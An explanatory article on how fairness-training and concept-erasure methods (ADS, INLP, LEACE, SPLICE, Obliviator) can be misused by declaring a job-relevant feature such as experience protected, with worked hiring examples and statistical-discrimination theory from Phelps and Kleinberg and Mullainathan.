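# How fairness training can be misused by declaring job-relevant features protected

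## The warning and the ideas behind it

Fairness training is a family of machine-learning methods that stop a model from basing its decisions on a particular attribute of a person, usually gender, race or age. The developer chooses the attribute and supplies its value for each person in the training data. The methods allow almost any choice, so a developer can also pick something that ought to count, such as a job applicant's work experience. The model then can't use experience and may base its decisions on gender, race or age instead.

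Suppose a company receives several thousand applications for engineering jobs, and a developer uses its records of past applicants to train a *classifier*, a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes. Each record has a *label*, the answer the classifier should learn to give (hired or not hired), and *features*, the facts it uses to predict that answer. If past recruiters favoured experienced people and also favoured men, an ordinary classifier will learn both preferences, because both help it match the labels. Declaring gender protected is meant to remove the preference for men. If the developer declares years of experience protected instead, the training removes the preference for experience and leaves the preference for men unchanged or makes it stronger. In either case, the company can truthfully say that its hiring model went through fairness training.

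Research papers often call the chosen attribute the "protected attribute". That name suggests that law or ethics already protects it, but the software does not check this. *Declared attribute* is a safer name for whatever the developer tells the method to protect. A *demographic attribute* is a personal characteristic, such as gender, race or age, that discrimination law or ethics usually protects. A *task-relevant feature* is one that bears on the outcome, as experience does for a job. Fairness training is intended for declared attributes that are demographic, and the misuse is to declare a task-relevant feature instead.

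### Where the warning comes from

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) presented the Adversarial Scrubber (ADS) in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*. ADS trains a text classifier against a second network that tries to guess the declared attribute from the classifier's *representation*, the list of numbers into which a model turns an input before classifying it. The researchers intended ADS for decisions such as hiring, credit and college admission, where the training data record human choices that were often biased.

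The warning takes up two sentences of the paper's ethics statement. If a developer declares a relevant feature protected, such as "experience for a job application", the system "may be forced to rely on sensitive demographic information for predictions". According to the paper, one can flag such systems by measuring the gap in true positive rate, which is the share of people in a class whom the classifier correctly puts in that class.

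The paper reports no experiment that tests this warning. It covers nine combinations of dataset and declared attribute, and the attribute is gender in seven, race in one and age in one. The warning is therefore an argument from how the method works, and "may" is the right verb because whether a model uses gender depends on the data and on the kind of penalty the developer uses.

One result in the paper bears indirectly on this misuse. Using tweets labeled with the author's age and gender, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues scrubbed age alone from the representation, then trained a *probe*, a separate classifier that tries to recover an attribute from the representation. The probe still recovered gender with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs up to 100) of 62.6, compared with 69.3 without scrubbing and 50 by chance. Scrubbing age therefore removed some of the gender information but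 left much of it. An attribute that nobody declared protected can thus remain available to the classifier, which is one ingredient of the misuse. We can't tell from these figures whether the classifier relies on that attribute more after scrubbing.

In the ethics statement, the authors partly concede this point. They accept that representations from ADS may contain sensitive information that nobody declared, but reply that the method reveals nothing that wasn't already in the dataset. This seems a fair answer to a worry about privacy, but it does little for the rejected applicant, whose complaint is about the weight the classifier gave to her gender, not about who learned it.

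### What became of it in later papers

Members of the same group later published several related methods, and the warning varied between papers. In *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022) shortened it to one sentence saying that a developer can misuse the method to remove "salient features" and classify people by demographic information, and they left out the job example and the check. Their next paper, *Sustaining Fairness via Incremental Learning* (2023), instead describes a developer making the system learn sensitive information rather than remove it. They think fairness metrics would catch this easily. Among the limitations, they also mention earlier findings that protecting one attribute can sometimes make a system biased with respect to other demographic groups, a problem similar to the 2021 worry but one that needs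 no bad intent.

*Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) repeats the original wording almost unchanged in an appendix, including the job applicant and the phrase "may be forced". This time the proposed check is statistical parity, which measures whether the classifier gives each answer equally often to every group, regardless of who deserves it. The paper also notes that what counts as sensitive varies with culture, ethics and law, and that its work assumes people can agree on it.

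A technical change in that paper makes the misuse easier. ADS requires the attribute declared protected to have a fixed number of categories, so a developer would first have to group years of experience into bands. The 2023 method also accepts continuous quantities, so the developer could enter years of experience directly.

The same paper includes an experiment fairly close to the misuse, although the authors present it simply as a test on images. They trained a classifier to predict whether a celebrity's photograph was labeled "attractive" and declared makeup protected. Makeup plausibly helps to predict that label and is plainly linked to gender. After erasure, a probe's accuracy at detecting makeup fell from 85.7% to 69.6%, and the difference in how the classifier treated faces with and without makeup fell from 0.94 to 0.54. Those figures concern only makeup, whereas a figure for gender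 would have been a first test of the warning.

The group did not include the warning in all its work. *Enhancing Group Fairness in Online Settings Using Oblique Decision Forests* (2023), which has the same first author, covers a rather different kind of method, for decisions that arrive one at a time. In its ethics statement, the group asks users to check the quality of their data and the accuracy of their demographic labels, but does not mention declaring the wrong attribute.

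The most recent version, in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), replaces experience with educational background and "sensitive demographic information" with "arbitrary personal information". The check is now demographic parity, another name for statistical parity. The broader description of the harm is probably more accurate, because a classifier that can no longer use education can use anything else in the file that helps it match the labels, not just gender. But the check is less suited to this broader harm. If the classifier starts to favour people who list sailing as a hobby, comparing men and women will detect this only to the extent that more men than women sail.

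None of these versions includes a test of the warning itself, and work on the methods continues. *KINDER* (2026), a fair-representation method from November, cites the ADS paper. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), from October, includes an evaluation on one of the tweet collections used in the ADS paper. It measures fairness by demographic parity and the gap in true positive rate.

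### Why deleting the gender column is not enough

A developer who wants a classifier to ignore gender might leave gender out of the inputs. Researchers call this "blindness" or "treatment parity". *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) reports that few of them favour it, because a learning algorithm can in effect recreate the missing attribute from the others. It does this through a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about another attribute and can stand in for it. A postcode can be a proxy for race where neighbourhoods are segregated, and so can taste in music. Several harmless-looking features may also act as a proxy when combined. For example, the language someone speaks at home is a much better clue to whether they are an immigrant when combined with the country they live in.

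Text makes the problem worse, because people's writing reveals a lot about them. The ADS paper tested BERT, a widely used language model, on tweets without giving it any information about who wrote them. A probe recovered the author's race from the model's representations with an F1 score of 74.3, against 50 for chance. After the model was trained to distinguish happy tweets from sad ones, the score rose to 81.7, even though the training didn't include the author's race and the task didn't require it.

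*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* opens with a hiring case in which an organisation building a résumé screener wants to be sure that a candidate's gender doesn't affect the decision. The representation has no gender column to delete, so the organisation has to train the information out of it, which requires data on each person's gender. Attribute-removal methods therefore take a sensitive attribute as an input, and they can be misused by entering a job-relevant feature instead.

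The misuse also reverses the usual worry about proxies, which is that a permitted feature such as postcode stands in for a forbidden one such as race. Here, gender stands in for experience. Tschantz credits the legal scholar Deborah Hellman with studying this reverse case, where a protected trait is a proxy for an unprotected one, and remarks that the mathematics stays the same but people's intuitions often flip.

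Tschantz calls it "substituting" when a classifier uses a proxy because it cannot use the target. In his example, two features each predict the outcome well enough, but one is more expensive to use, so the classifier uses it only when the other is forbidden. Other algorithms, such as ridge regression, tend to use every permitted feature that correlates with the outcome, so they use the proxy whether or not the target is available. A hiring classifier could start using gender only after experience was declared protected, in which case the declaration caused the discrimination, or it could have used gender all along, in which case the declaration removed a legitimate reason for its decisions and left the illegitimate one in place. Applicants have a grievance either way, but to show that the declaration caused the harm, an investigator has to compare the model with one trained without the declaration.

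### Three cases that look alike in code

Each ADS training example consists of a text x, a label y and a declared attribute z. The program handles z as a column of category numbers, and its calculation does not depend on what the categories stand for. The later methods are just as general. This generality is useful because someone who wants to protect religion or disability does not need a researcher to build a special version. It also makes the technique *dual-use*, meaning that the same tool can serve good or harmful purposes without modification.

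In an honest use of the method, the developer sets the protected demographic attribute, z, to gender because past recruiters favoured men and the company wants to stop doing so. The method was designed for this purpose.

A developer can mean well and still wrongly declare a job-relevant feature protected. Suppose the women in a company's records have fewer years of experience on average because more of them took career breaks. The developer concludes that experience is a proxy for gender and sets the protected attribute z to years of experience. That might be right for some jobs, but correlation alone is a poor guide to which features to protect. Tschantz points out that almost any interesting variable correlates at least weakly with something like race. His example is a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result correlates with race, yet a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell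 anaemia is hardly using it as a proxy for race. A developer who protects every feature that correlates with gender will leave the classifier with very little legitimate information.

The misuse can be deliberate. A developer who wants a model that prefers men, or would not mind one, declares experience protected because the resulting model will be labelled fair. A rule that openly scored men higher would be much easier to discover. The papers that contain the warning describe no real instance of this, so how often it happens, if at all, is unknown.

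The well-meaning developer and the malicious one can run the same program on the same data and get the same model. No test of the model can tell them apart, though other evidence, such as their emails, might. This may not matter much for detection. Tschantz notes that authors write of both intentional and unintentional proxy discrimination, and infers that they think intent makes it worse but isn't required. The same view makes sense here, because a qualified woman whom the classifier rejects loses the job either way. A check should look for the effect first and consider motive only when someone has to assign blame.

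To tell the intended use from the other two, a reviewer has to know something about the task as well as what z contains. A rule that flagged every declared attribute that is not demographic would also catch some good uses. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* includes a test with coloured images of handwritten digits. The background colour mostly matched the digit in the training images but gave no information about it in the test images. With the colour declared protected, accuracy on the test images rose from 79.9% to 87.1%. Background colour is no more a demographic attribute than work experience is, yet removing it helps, while removing work experience may do harm. The code does not contain the knowledge of the task that a reviewer needs to see why.

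## How training removes whatever attribute it is given

Methods for removing an attribute fall into two broad groups. A *dependence penalty* penalises any statistical link between the declared attribute and the model's output or representation during training. A *use penalty* deletes a feature or penalises the model for giving it weight. ADS is a dependence penalty, although the 2021 warning about it reads more like a description of a use penalty.

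### The Adversarial Scrubber, step by step

ADS connects four neural networks. The *encoder*, which is BERT, turns a text x into a representation. The *scrubber*, a small network with two layers, turns that representation into a new one, u. The other two networks both take u as input. The *target classifier* predicts the label y, and the *bias discriminator* predicts the declared attribute z. In a hiring system that used ADS as its designers intended, the target classifier would predict whether past recruiters hired the applicant, and the discriminator would predict the applicant's gender. Training aims to produce a u from which the classifier can easily predict y but the discriminator cannot predict z.

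Training alternates between two updates, each on a small random batch of examples:

1. The program adjusts the discriminator alone, so that it predicts z from u more accurately.
2. The program leaves the discriminator as it is and adjusts the other three networks together to make the following quantity, the *loss*, smaller.

L_c(c(u), y) − λ1·H(d(u)) + λ2·δ(d(u))

Here c(u) and d(u) are the probabilities that the target classifier and the discriminator give to each possible answer. L_c is the classifier's error on the label, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. H is *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the discriminator is. With two categories, H is 0.69 when the discriminator gives each of them 50%, 0.33 when it gives them 90% and 10%, and zero when it gives one of them 100%. H has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the discriminator becomes less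 certain, and training changes u until z is harder to predict from it. The last term, δ, is roughly the probability that the discriminator gives to the person's true category. It has a plus sign, so training lowers it. The developer sets λ1 and λ2, which determine how much each term counts.

The two updates work against each other. If the encoder stops recording pronouns, the discriminator can learn to rely on mentions of a women's college or a netball club instead, and later updates suppress those clues too.

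The δ term has a flaw when z has only two categories. Training can reduce the term by making the discriminator predict the wrong gender every time, but then reversing the prediction reveals the correct gender. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues noticed this and set λ2 to zero in eight of their nine experiments, including both of those below.

They also prove that training can converge without leaking z. The proof assumes a discriminator that predicts z from u as well as possible, which nobody can guarantee in practice. Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg had earlier found that a newly trained classifier can often recover z even when the discriminator does no better than chance. The ADS researchers therefore tested their method with a probe that they trained after ADS had finished.

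Two of their datasets appear throughout this literature. Biographies contains about 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labelled with the subject's gender and one of 28 occupations. DIAL contains tweets labelled happy or sad, with the author's race inferred from dialect. The table gives the probe's F1 scores in 2021.

| Representation | Biographies: gender | Biographies: occupation | DIAL: race | DIAL: sentiment |
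|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 3.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT before any task training | 99.2 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 63.9 |
| BERT trained on the task | 62.3 | 99.9 | 81.7 | 76.9 |
| ADS | 57.1 | 99.9 | 58.2 | 72.9 |

The drop in the race score on DIAL clearly came from scrubbing, which cut it by more than 23 points and the sentiment score by 4. On Biographies, most of the drop in the gender score came from ordinary training on occupations, before any scrubbing, and ADS lowered it by only another 5 points. *Minimum description length*, which measures how much effort a probe needs to predict the attribute, shows the same difference. Scrubbing raised it by 65% on DIAL but by only about 0.1% on Biographies. The Biographies result is therefore weaker evidence that ADS removes much, although it looks better because the occupation score didn't fall at all.

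*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes *adversarial debiasing*, which trains a predictor against an adversary, a second model that learns to predict the protected attribute z from the predictor's final output alone. Each training step starts with the change to the predictor's weights that would reduce its error, removes any part of that change that would help the adversary, and adds a change meant to increase the adversary's error. The output should end up unrelated to z. If the adversary also receives the true label, the output may differ between groups, but only as far as the labels do.

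### Null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, did without an adversary. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), starts from a finished representation and repeats a short procedure:

1. Train a linear probe to predict z. Such a probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results, and decides by whether the total is above or below a threshold.
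2. Remove from every representation the part that this probe used. If x is the representation and w the list of weights, the new representation is x − (w·x / w·w)w, where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and continue until no linear probe beats guessing the most common category.

If a representation consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and a probe has weights (1, 1), the probe's total is 7. The formula subtracts 3.5 from each number, which leaves (−0.5, 0.5) and a total of 0. The total becomes 0 for everybody else as well, so the probe can no longer use it to predict z. But the difference between the two numbers remains and may also carry information about z that a second probe could detect, so the procedure has to repeat.

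For BERT on the Biographies data, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 gender probes, which can remove up to 300 of the 768 dimensions in a standard BERT representation. They trained each probe on people from one randomly chosen occupation, because gender can be undetectable across the whole dataset and still be detectable among nurses. They then retrained the final layer of the occupation classifier. Its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the gap in true positive rate between men and women, averaged over occupations, roughly halved from 0.184 to 0.095.

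The 99.9 in the ADS table looks odd next to that starting accuracy of 80.9%. INLP's BERT had no task training, which must explain some of the difference, but a nearly perfect score over 28 occupations is still somewhat suspicious.

INLP is faster and more predictable than adversarial training, and it doesn't need task labels until the final layer. But it protects z only from linear probes, as the INLP paper states.

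### Use penalties

A use penalty targets a model's direct use of a feature. The simplest one deletes the column for years of experience before training. A softer one keeps the column and adds λ·|w_exp| to the loss, where w_exp is a linear model's weight on experience. If λ is large enough, the weight goes to zero, which has the same effect as deleting the column.

Experience has no column in text and no single weight in a neural network, but a developer can edit the input and penalise any change in the output. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) describes one version of this method, called counterfactual logit pairing. For each training text x, the program makes a copy x′ that mentions a different identity, such as "woman" in place of "man". It adds |g(x) − g(x′)| to the loss, where g is the score that the model later converts into a probability.

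In a linear model, penalising the difference between the scores before and after an edit amounts to penalising the weight on the edited feature. If an edit changes experience by Δ years and nothing else, the two scores differ by exactly |w_exp·Δ|, which is zero only when w_exp is zero.

Some edits should change the output. The 2018 paper therefore lets the developer restrict which edits the program makes, so that training doesn't force equal scores on pairs that really are different. Changing "ten years as a structural engineer" to "one year", for example, clearly should change the score. But the developer writes the restriction, and a developer who has declared experience protected won't exclude that edit.

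Researchers have since applied the idea to large language models. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) compares pairs of prompts with the same task and context that differ only in a demographic expression. Since a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, the method requires similar behaviour on the task, not identical text. According to the paper, standard reward models and reinforcement learning do not enforce this similarity on their own.

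### Methods that followed

Most later work on dependence penalties has tried to remove z more thoroughly, to do less damage to everything else, or both. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi replaced the adversary with a measure from data compression, the number of bits needed to encode a set of representations. Their training increases this number for people in the same category of z, which spreads their representations out, while keeping those of the whole population compact. This forces the groups to overlap. In 2023, LEACE replaced INLP's long loop with a single formula that removes all linear correlation between the representations and z while moving the representations as little as possible.

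Changing the representations only slightly can still remove useful information. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, give the example of a program that screens CVs. Some professions are strongly associated with one gender, so removing gender markers can also remove information about a candidate's profession. Their method, SPLICE, keeps LEACE's condition and also requires the covariance between the representation and the label y (how far the two vary together) to stay exactly the same.

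One test of LEACE and SPLICE used language models that complete sentences about professions with "he" or "she". Some of the profession words are gendered only by stereotype ("plumber"), and others are gendered by definition ("waitress"). In Llama 2 7B, both methods nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes. The effect of factual gender, measured as a multiplier on the odds of "he", fell from 15.7 to 12.1 with LEACE but rose to 24.3 with SPLICE. It is debatable whether that rise counts as preserving the effect.

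SPLICE's benefit disappears in a very common situation. Holsteg and colleagues prove that SPLICE and LEACE give exactly the same predictions if the developer retrains the final linear layer afterwards without the usual penalty on large weights. SPLICE would also be a doubtful safeguard against the misuse. When z is experience and y is past recruiters' decisions, SPLICE preserves the representation's covariance with those decisions, which reflect any preference the recruiters had for men.

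Methods meant to defeat nonlinear as well as linear probes have also improved. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that leaves part of the representation independent of z. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, reduce a quantity called HSIC, which measures how closely the similarities between pairs of people in the representation match their similarities in z. With suitable similarity measures, HSIC is zero only if the representation and z are independent. Their method, Obliviator, reduced probes' accuracy at predicting the attribute to chance on Biographies and DIAL, while the best earlier method, in a comparison that included ADS, left it 12 to 14 points above chance. Erasure also reduced task accuracy less on more capable language models, whose representations already separate gender and occupation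 more.

The newest of these methods, in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, combines HSIC with an *autoencoder*. One network compresses the representation, and a second must rebuild the original from the compressed version and the value of z. Because the second network is given z, the compressed version doesn't need to contain z, but it does need to contain everything else. On Biographies with BERT, this method kept about 74% accuracy on occupation with gender prediction near chance, whereas Obliviator kept 56% without occupation labels and 61% with them.

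The method's guarantee assumes that everything else about a person is statistically independent of z, which the paper describes as an idealisation. This assumption is doubtful for gender and false for work experience, because age, seniority, salary and CV length all increase with experience. When other attributes depend on z in this way, no method can erase z completely and keep all the other information.

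### The same code with a different column

ADS, INLP and Obliviator never check what the attribute z means. Suppose a developer sorts applicants into four bands by years of experience and puts the band number in the column named "gender". ADS must now handle four categories instead of two, which the program can do by counting the distinct values. The discriminator then learns to recognise job titles, graduation dates and long lists of employers, and the second update suppresses these clues just as it would have suppressed pronouns. INLP trains its probes to predict experience and projects out the directions they find. Obliviator needs only a measure of how similar two values of z are, which is as easy to define for years of experience as for gender.

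Researchers use this generality. Zhang and colleagues write that users determine which biases count as undesirable by choosing the protected variable, and their opening example is "gender or zip code". Ravfogel and colleagues suggest removing verb tense, part of speech or the topic of a text. Holsteg and colleagues removed information about the language of a comment in one experiment and about whether a person was smiling in another. The ADS paper's ethics statement says that the method is for users who already know which attributes they want to protect, which leaves the decision entirely to them.

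Software documentation doesn't provide guidance on which attributes to declare as sensitive. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined the online documentation of 20 bias-mitigation tools, including adversarial methods in two popular toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn. It checked for eight characteristics, such as the compatible models and the definition of fairness. For 13 of the 20 tools, the documentation didn't clearly state even what form the sensitive attribute can take, such as whether it may have more than two categories. None of the eight characteristics concerns which attributes a developer should declare.

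The developer might not see a problem in its own results either. Removing experience from a hiring model will probably make it less accurate at reproducing past decisions, but removing race from DIAL also reduced accuracy, as did applying INLP to Biographies. Practitioners expect fairness training to reduce accuracy somewhat, so a moderate loss looks normal.

### Ignoring an attribute and being independent of it

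Zhang and colleagues constructed a small example that distinguishes the two kinds of penalty. Restated in terms of hiring, r is 1 for an experienced applicant and 0 for a novice, and u is the score on a work test. (This u is not the scrubber's output.) Experienced applicants score one point higher on average, and an applicant's underlying skill affects both the test score and the outcome y. An ordinary model learns to rank applicants by 0.7u + 0.7r, so experience helps them both directly and through the test score.

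A use penalty on r removes the direct part. The model still ranks people by u, and experienced applicants still rank higher on average because they do better on the test. The rule allows this because the model treats two people with equal test scores the same, whatever their experience.

Zhang and colleagues instead applied a dependence penalty, using an adversary trained to predict r from the model's output. The model learned approximately 0.6u − 0.6r, plus a constant. It satisfies the penalty by giving r a negative weight, which counts experience against an applicant by just enough to cancel the experienced group's advantage on the test, so the two groups get the same average output. A novice with a test score of 2 therefore ranks above an experienced person with a score of 2.5.

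The same thing happens in real data when z is closely tied to the label. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the declared attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for one. This attribute is clinical rather than demographic. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The researchers measured performance by how often a linear model scores a random positive image above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

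LEACE lowered that figure from 0.907 to 0.731. Measured against images with neither condition, detection fell from 0.95 to 0.61 for treated collapsed lungs, but only from 0.89 to 0.81 for untreated ones. The tube had made a collapsed lung easier to detect before erasure, but made it harder to detect afterwards, much as experience became a handicap in the toy example. The effect was mainly limited to linear models. A small neural network lost only 0.021 overall, because LEACE had made the information unusable by linear models without destroying it.

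He and colleagues propose removing z only among patients with the same diagnosis. The output may then differ between people with and without a tube only as far as their diagnoses differ. This is the milder requirement that Zhang and colleagues got by showing the adversary the true label. With this change, the loss fell from 0.176 to 0.042. They also prove that when z and the label are associated, no representation that is still useful to a linear model can satisfy both the overall requirement and the one within each diagnosis, so a developer has to choose. A developer who declares experience protected would therefore harm the task less with the conditional version, because it lets the model keep the part of experience that the label already reflects.

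Under a use penalty on experience, a model can still use every proxy for experience, including gender, without penalty. If the men in the records have longer careers on average, a model that has lost the experience column can recover some of the lost accuracy by favouring men, which is the outcome the paper warns about. Under a dependence penalty, favouring men for that reason would make the scores track experience again, and the penalty would rise. The paper's warning is about ADS, but ADS imposes a dependence penalty, which discourages this particular substitution when the method works well. The penalty does not discourage a preference for men that is unrelated to experience, and a model can also keep a preference that is related to experience by offsetting it elsewhere, as the negative weight on r did for the test score.

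## When suppressing experience makes a model use gender

Economists studied this kind of substitution in human employers decades before fairness training existed. An employer who can't observe something relevant about an applicant has a reason to consider the applicant's group instead, even if the employer doesn't dislike that group. Similarly, when experience is deleted from a hiring model's inputs, the model can predict better by using gender in its place. A dependence penalty on experience mostly avoids this problem, because it also penalises using gender as a substitute.

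### A weaker signal gives the group average more weight

Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, modelled an employer who gives each applicant a test. The score equals the applicant's true quality, q, plus a random error. The employer also knows which group the applicant belongs to and the average quality of that group. If quality and error both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the best estimate of an applicant's quality is a weighted mean:

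estimate = k × score + (1 − k) × group average

k = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(error))

Var means variance, a measure of how widely a quantity spreads around its average. With a precise test, k is close to 1 and the employer can ignore the group. As the test gets noisier, k falls and the group average gets more weight. Fang and Moro (2010) point out in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* that with a very noisy test, the estimate stays near the group average whatever the applicant scores.

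Suppose quality averages 60 among men and 50 among women, with a variance of 100 in each group, and a man and a woman both score 70 on the test. If the test's error variance is 25, k is 0.8, and the employer estimates the man's quality at 68 and the woman's at 66. If the error variance is 300, k is 0.25, and the estimates are 62.5 and 55. With no test, the estimates are the group averages, 60 and 50. The gap between the estimates grows from 2 points to 7.5 and then to 10, although neither the applicants nor the employer's attitude to them has changed.

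Phelps compared this employer to a traveller in a strange town who never eats at the hotel, because he believes hotel restaurants are usually worse and finding out about each one would cost too much. The employer likewise uses sex or skin colour as "a proxy for relevant data not sampled". Deleting years of experience from a hiring model's inputs amounts to replacing a good test with a poor one.

Some economists objected that this isn't discrimination. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) defines economic discrimination as unequal pay for equal productivity. By that definition, an employer who pays each group according to its true average does not discriminate between groups, no matter how much it underpays some individuals. Aigner and Cain found it "disconcerting" that Phelps assumed a difference in average ability. They also argued that employers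 who misjudge the averages will lose money to competitors who judge them correctly, so mistaken beliefs shouldn't last.

That last argument is not very reassuring for a classifier trained on past hiring decisions, which reproduces any mistake that recruiters made about women's average productivity. As for the definition, Phelps had already written that discrimination "is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical".

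A group with noisier signals can also lose when the averages are equal. Suppose both groups average 50, with k at 0.8 for men and 0.25 for women. At a score of 70, a man gets an estimate of 66 and a woman gets 55. At a score of 30, the man gets 34 and the woman gets 45. These differences cancel out across all applicants, but if a company hires only from the top of the list, only the differences that harm women affect who gets hired. Fang and Moro describe a result by Cornell and Welch that as the number of applicants per job grows, the probability that the group with more informative signals takes every job approaches one. Deleting experience could have this effect if women's files contain less other evidence of ability than men's.

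### A theorem about hidden features

Phelps's formula needs normal distributions and a single test. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved a much more general result. In their model, each applicant has a combination of features and belongs to an advantaged group, A, or a disadvantaged group, D. A decision-maker ranks applicants by estimated quality and admits them from the top. Hiding a feature puts applicants who differ only in that feature into one *cell*, and everyone in a cell gets the cell's average quality as their estimate. The theorem has four assumptions:

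- True quality depends only on the features. Two applicants with the same features are equally good, whatever their group.
- Every combination of features occurs in both groups.
- The better a combination of features is, the higher the ratio of A-applicants to D-applicants who have it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this the disadvantage condition.
- Different sets of applicants don't have equal average quality by coincidence.

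The theorem applies to any rule that ignores group and has at least one cell containing applicants of different quality. If every cell is split by group, so that A-applicants and D-applicants get separate averages, the average quality of the people admitted will be at least as high for every number of places, and higher for some. Group D's share of places will be no higher for any number of places, and lower for some. If the decision-maker can see all the features, splitting by group gains nothing, because group has no effect on true quality once the features are known. Group membership becomes useful when a feature is hidden, and using it then harms the disadvantaged group.

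The proof starts with a single mixed cell. By the disadvantage condition, the A-applicants in it tend to have the better combinations of features, so their average is higher than the D-applicants' average, and the average of the whole cell lies between the two. Splitting the cell therefore moves its A-applicants up the ranking and its D-applicants down, which puts better applicants earlier on average. The proof then splits the remaining mixed cells one at a time. Each split changes quality and group D's share in the same directions as the first, so the total change does too.

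In one of the paper's examples, an applicant needs two features to be good at the job. In a hiring version, these could be a licence, which the employer can see, and experience, which it can't. Suppose there are two equally large groups. In group A, 90% have the licence and 80% have the experience, while in group D the figures are 10% and 20%. Within each group, the two features are independent. Of all licensed applicants, 74% are good, but the figure is 80% in group A and 20% in group D. An employer who could see experience would treat two licensed, experienced applicants identically, whatever their group. An employer who can't see it uses group instead, and ranks every licensed D-applicant far below every licensed A-applicant, even those with the same experience.

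The disadvantage condition is fairly strong, and the theorem can fail without it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which group A has the higher average quality, 0.182 against 0.174, but group D has more of the very best applicants. When they hide one of the two features, D-applicants have the higher average at both values of the other, 0.825 against 0.72 at one and 0.05 against 0.047 at the other. Group membership again helps predict quality, but a model that uses it now favours group D. So knowing that men have more experience on average is not enough to predict whom a model will favour once experience is removed. The pattern has to hold among people who look the same on the remaining features.

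They also found that group membership can be more useful than a real qualification. Suppose an applicant is good if they have at least two of three skills, and each skill occurs in 90% of group A and 10% of group D. The groups are the same size, and the employer must hire half the applicants after checking one fact about each. If the employer hires everyone with a particular skill, 91% of the recruits are good. If it hires everyone in group A, 97% are good, although group has no effect on quality once the skills are known. A method that limits how many features a model may use could therefore drop a skill and keep gender.

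The theorem shows that a decision-maker who can't see a relevant feature would benefit from using group membership. Whether a model can do so depends on the training method. Two small populations illustrate this.

### When gender matters only through experience

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 350 of the men and 150 of the women are experienced. For both men and women, 90% of the experienced applicants are qualified, and 10% of the inexperienced ones are.

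| | Experienced | Of these, qualified | Not experienced | Of these, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 350 | 315 | 150 | 15 |
| Women | 150 | 135 | 350 | 35 |

The labels record who is truly qualified, and a model's accuracy is the share of the 1,000 people it classifies correctly. A model with access to every feature should select the experienced applicants and reject the rest. It will correctly classify 450 of the 500 people it selects and 450 of the 500 it rejects, so its accuracy is 90%. Knowing gender doesn't improve accuracy, because an experienced woman is as likely to be qualified as an experienced man.

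Now the developer deletes the experience column and keeps gender. Of the 500 men, 330 (66%) are qualified, compared with 170 (34%) of the 500 women. The most accurate rule is now to select every man and reject every woman, which is right 66% of the time. This rule rejects all 170 qualified women, 135 of whom are experienced, and produces the largest possible gap in true positive rate, 100% for men and 0% for women. The labels were not biased against women. The model uses gender only because it is the best remaining clue to experience.

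A dependence penalty on experience rules this out. Selecting every man selects 70% of experienced applicants but only 30% of the others, so the output still depends heavily on experience. If the output has to be independent of experience, the model must select the same proportion of each. Let p₁ be the proportion of experienced applicants it selects and p₀ the proportion of the others. Rejecting everyone gives 500 correct answers. Selecting an experienced applicant instead of rejecting them adds 0.8 correct answers on average (0.9 − 0.1), and selecting one of the others takes away 0.8. With 500 people of each kind, the total is

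correct answers = 500 + 400 × (p₁ − p₀)

This formula gives 900 for selecting on experience and 660 for selecting every man. If p₁ and p₀ are equal, it gives 500 whatever else the model does, so a rule that is independent of experience is right no more than 50% of the time, even if it uses gender. Such a model may still favour men by accident, but training doesn't reward it for doing so.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's other main theorem is that for any rule that simplifies by hiding features, another rule admits stronger candidates and gives the disadvantaged group a larger share of places. Suppose the company fills 500 places from the same population by lottery, because it can see neither experience nor gender. On average, half of its recruits will be qualified and half will be women. If it instead uses experience to identify strong female candidates, taking the 150 experienced women first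 and filling the other 350 places by lottery, about 57% of its recruits will be qualified and about 59% will be women.

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about regulators. In its model, a regulator decides what information an algorithm may use, and someone else then chooses the most accurate algorithm. The regulator can ban a feature, or blur it by adding noise or merging its values. The paper considers all regulators who prefer smaller errors for both groups and a smaller gap between them, however they balance these aims. It proves that if the algorithm may use group identity, completely excluding another feature makes all of these regulators worse off. This holds for any feature that would change the best decision for somebody in the group with more errors, or for somebody in each group if their errors are equal. Experience in the example meets this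 condition, and deleting it raises the error rate from 10% to 34% for both men and women.

Those equal error rates also show a weakness in this way of measuring fairness. The model's only mistakes are selecting 170 unqualified men and rejecting 170 qualified women, so the overall error rate is the same for both groups even though men get every job.

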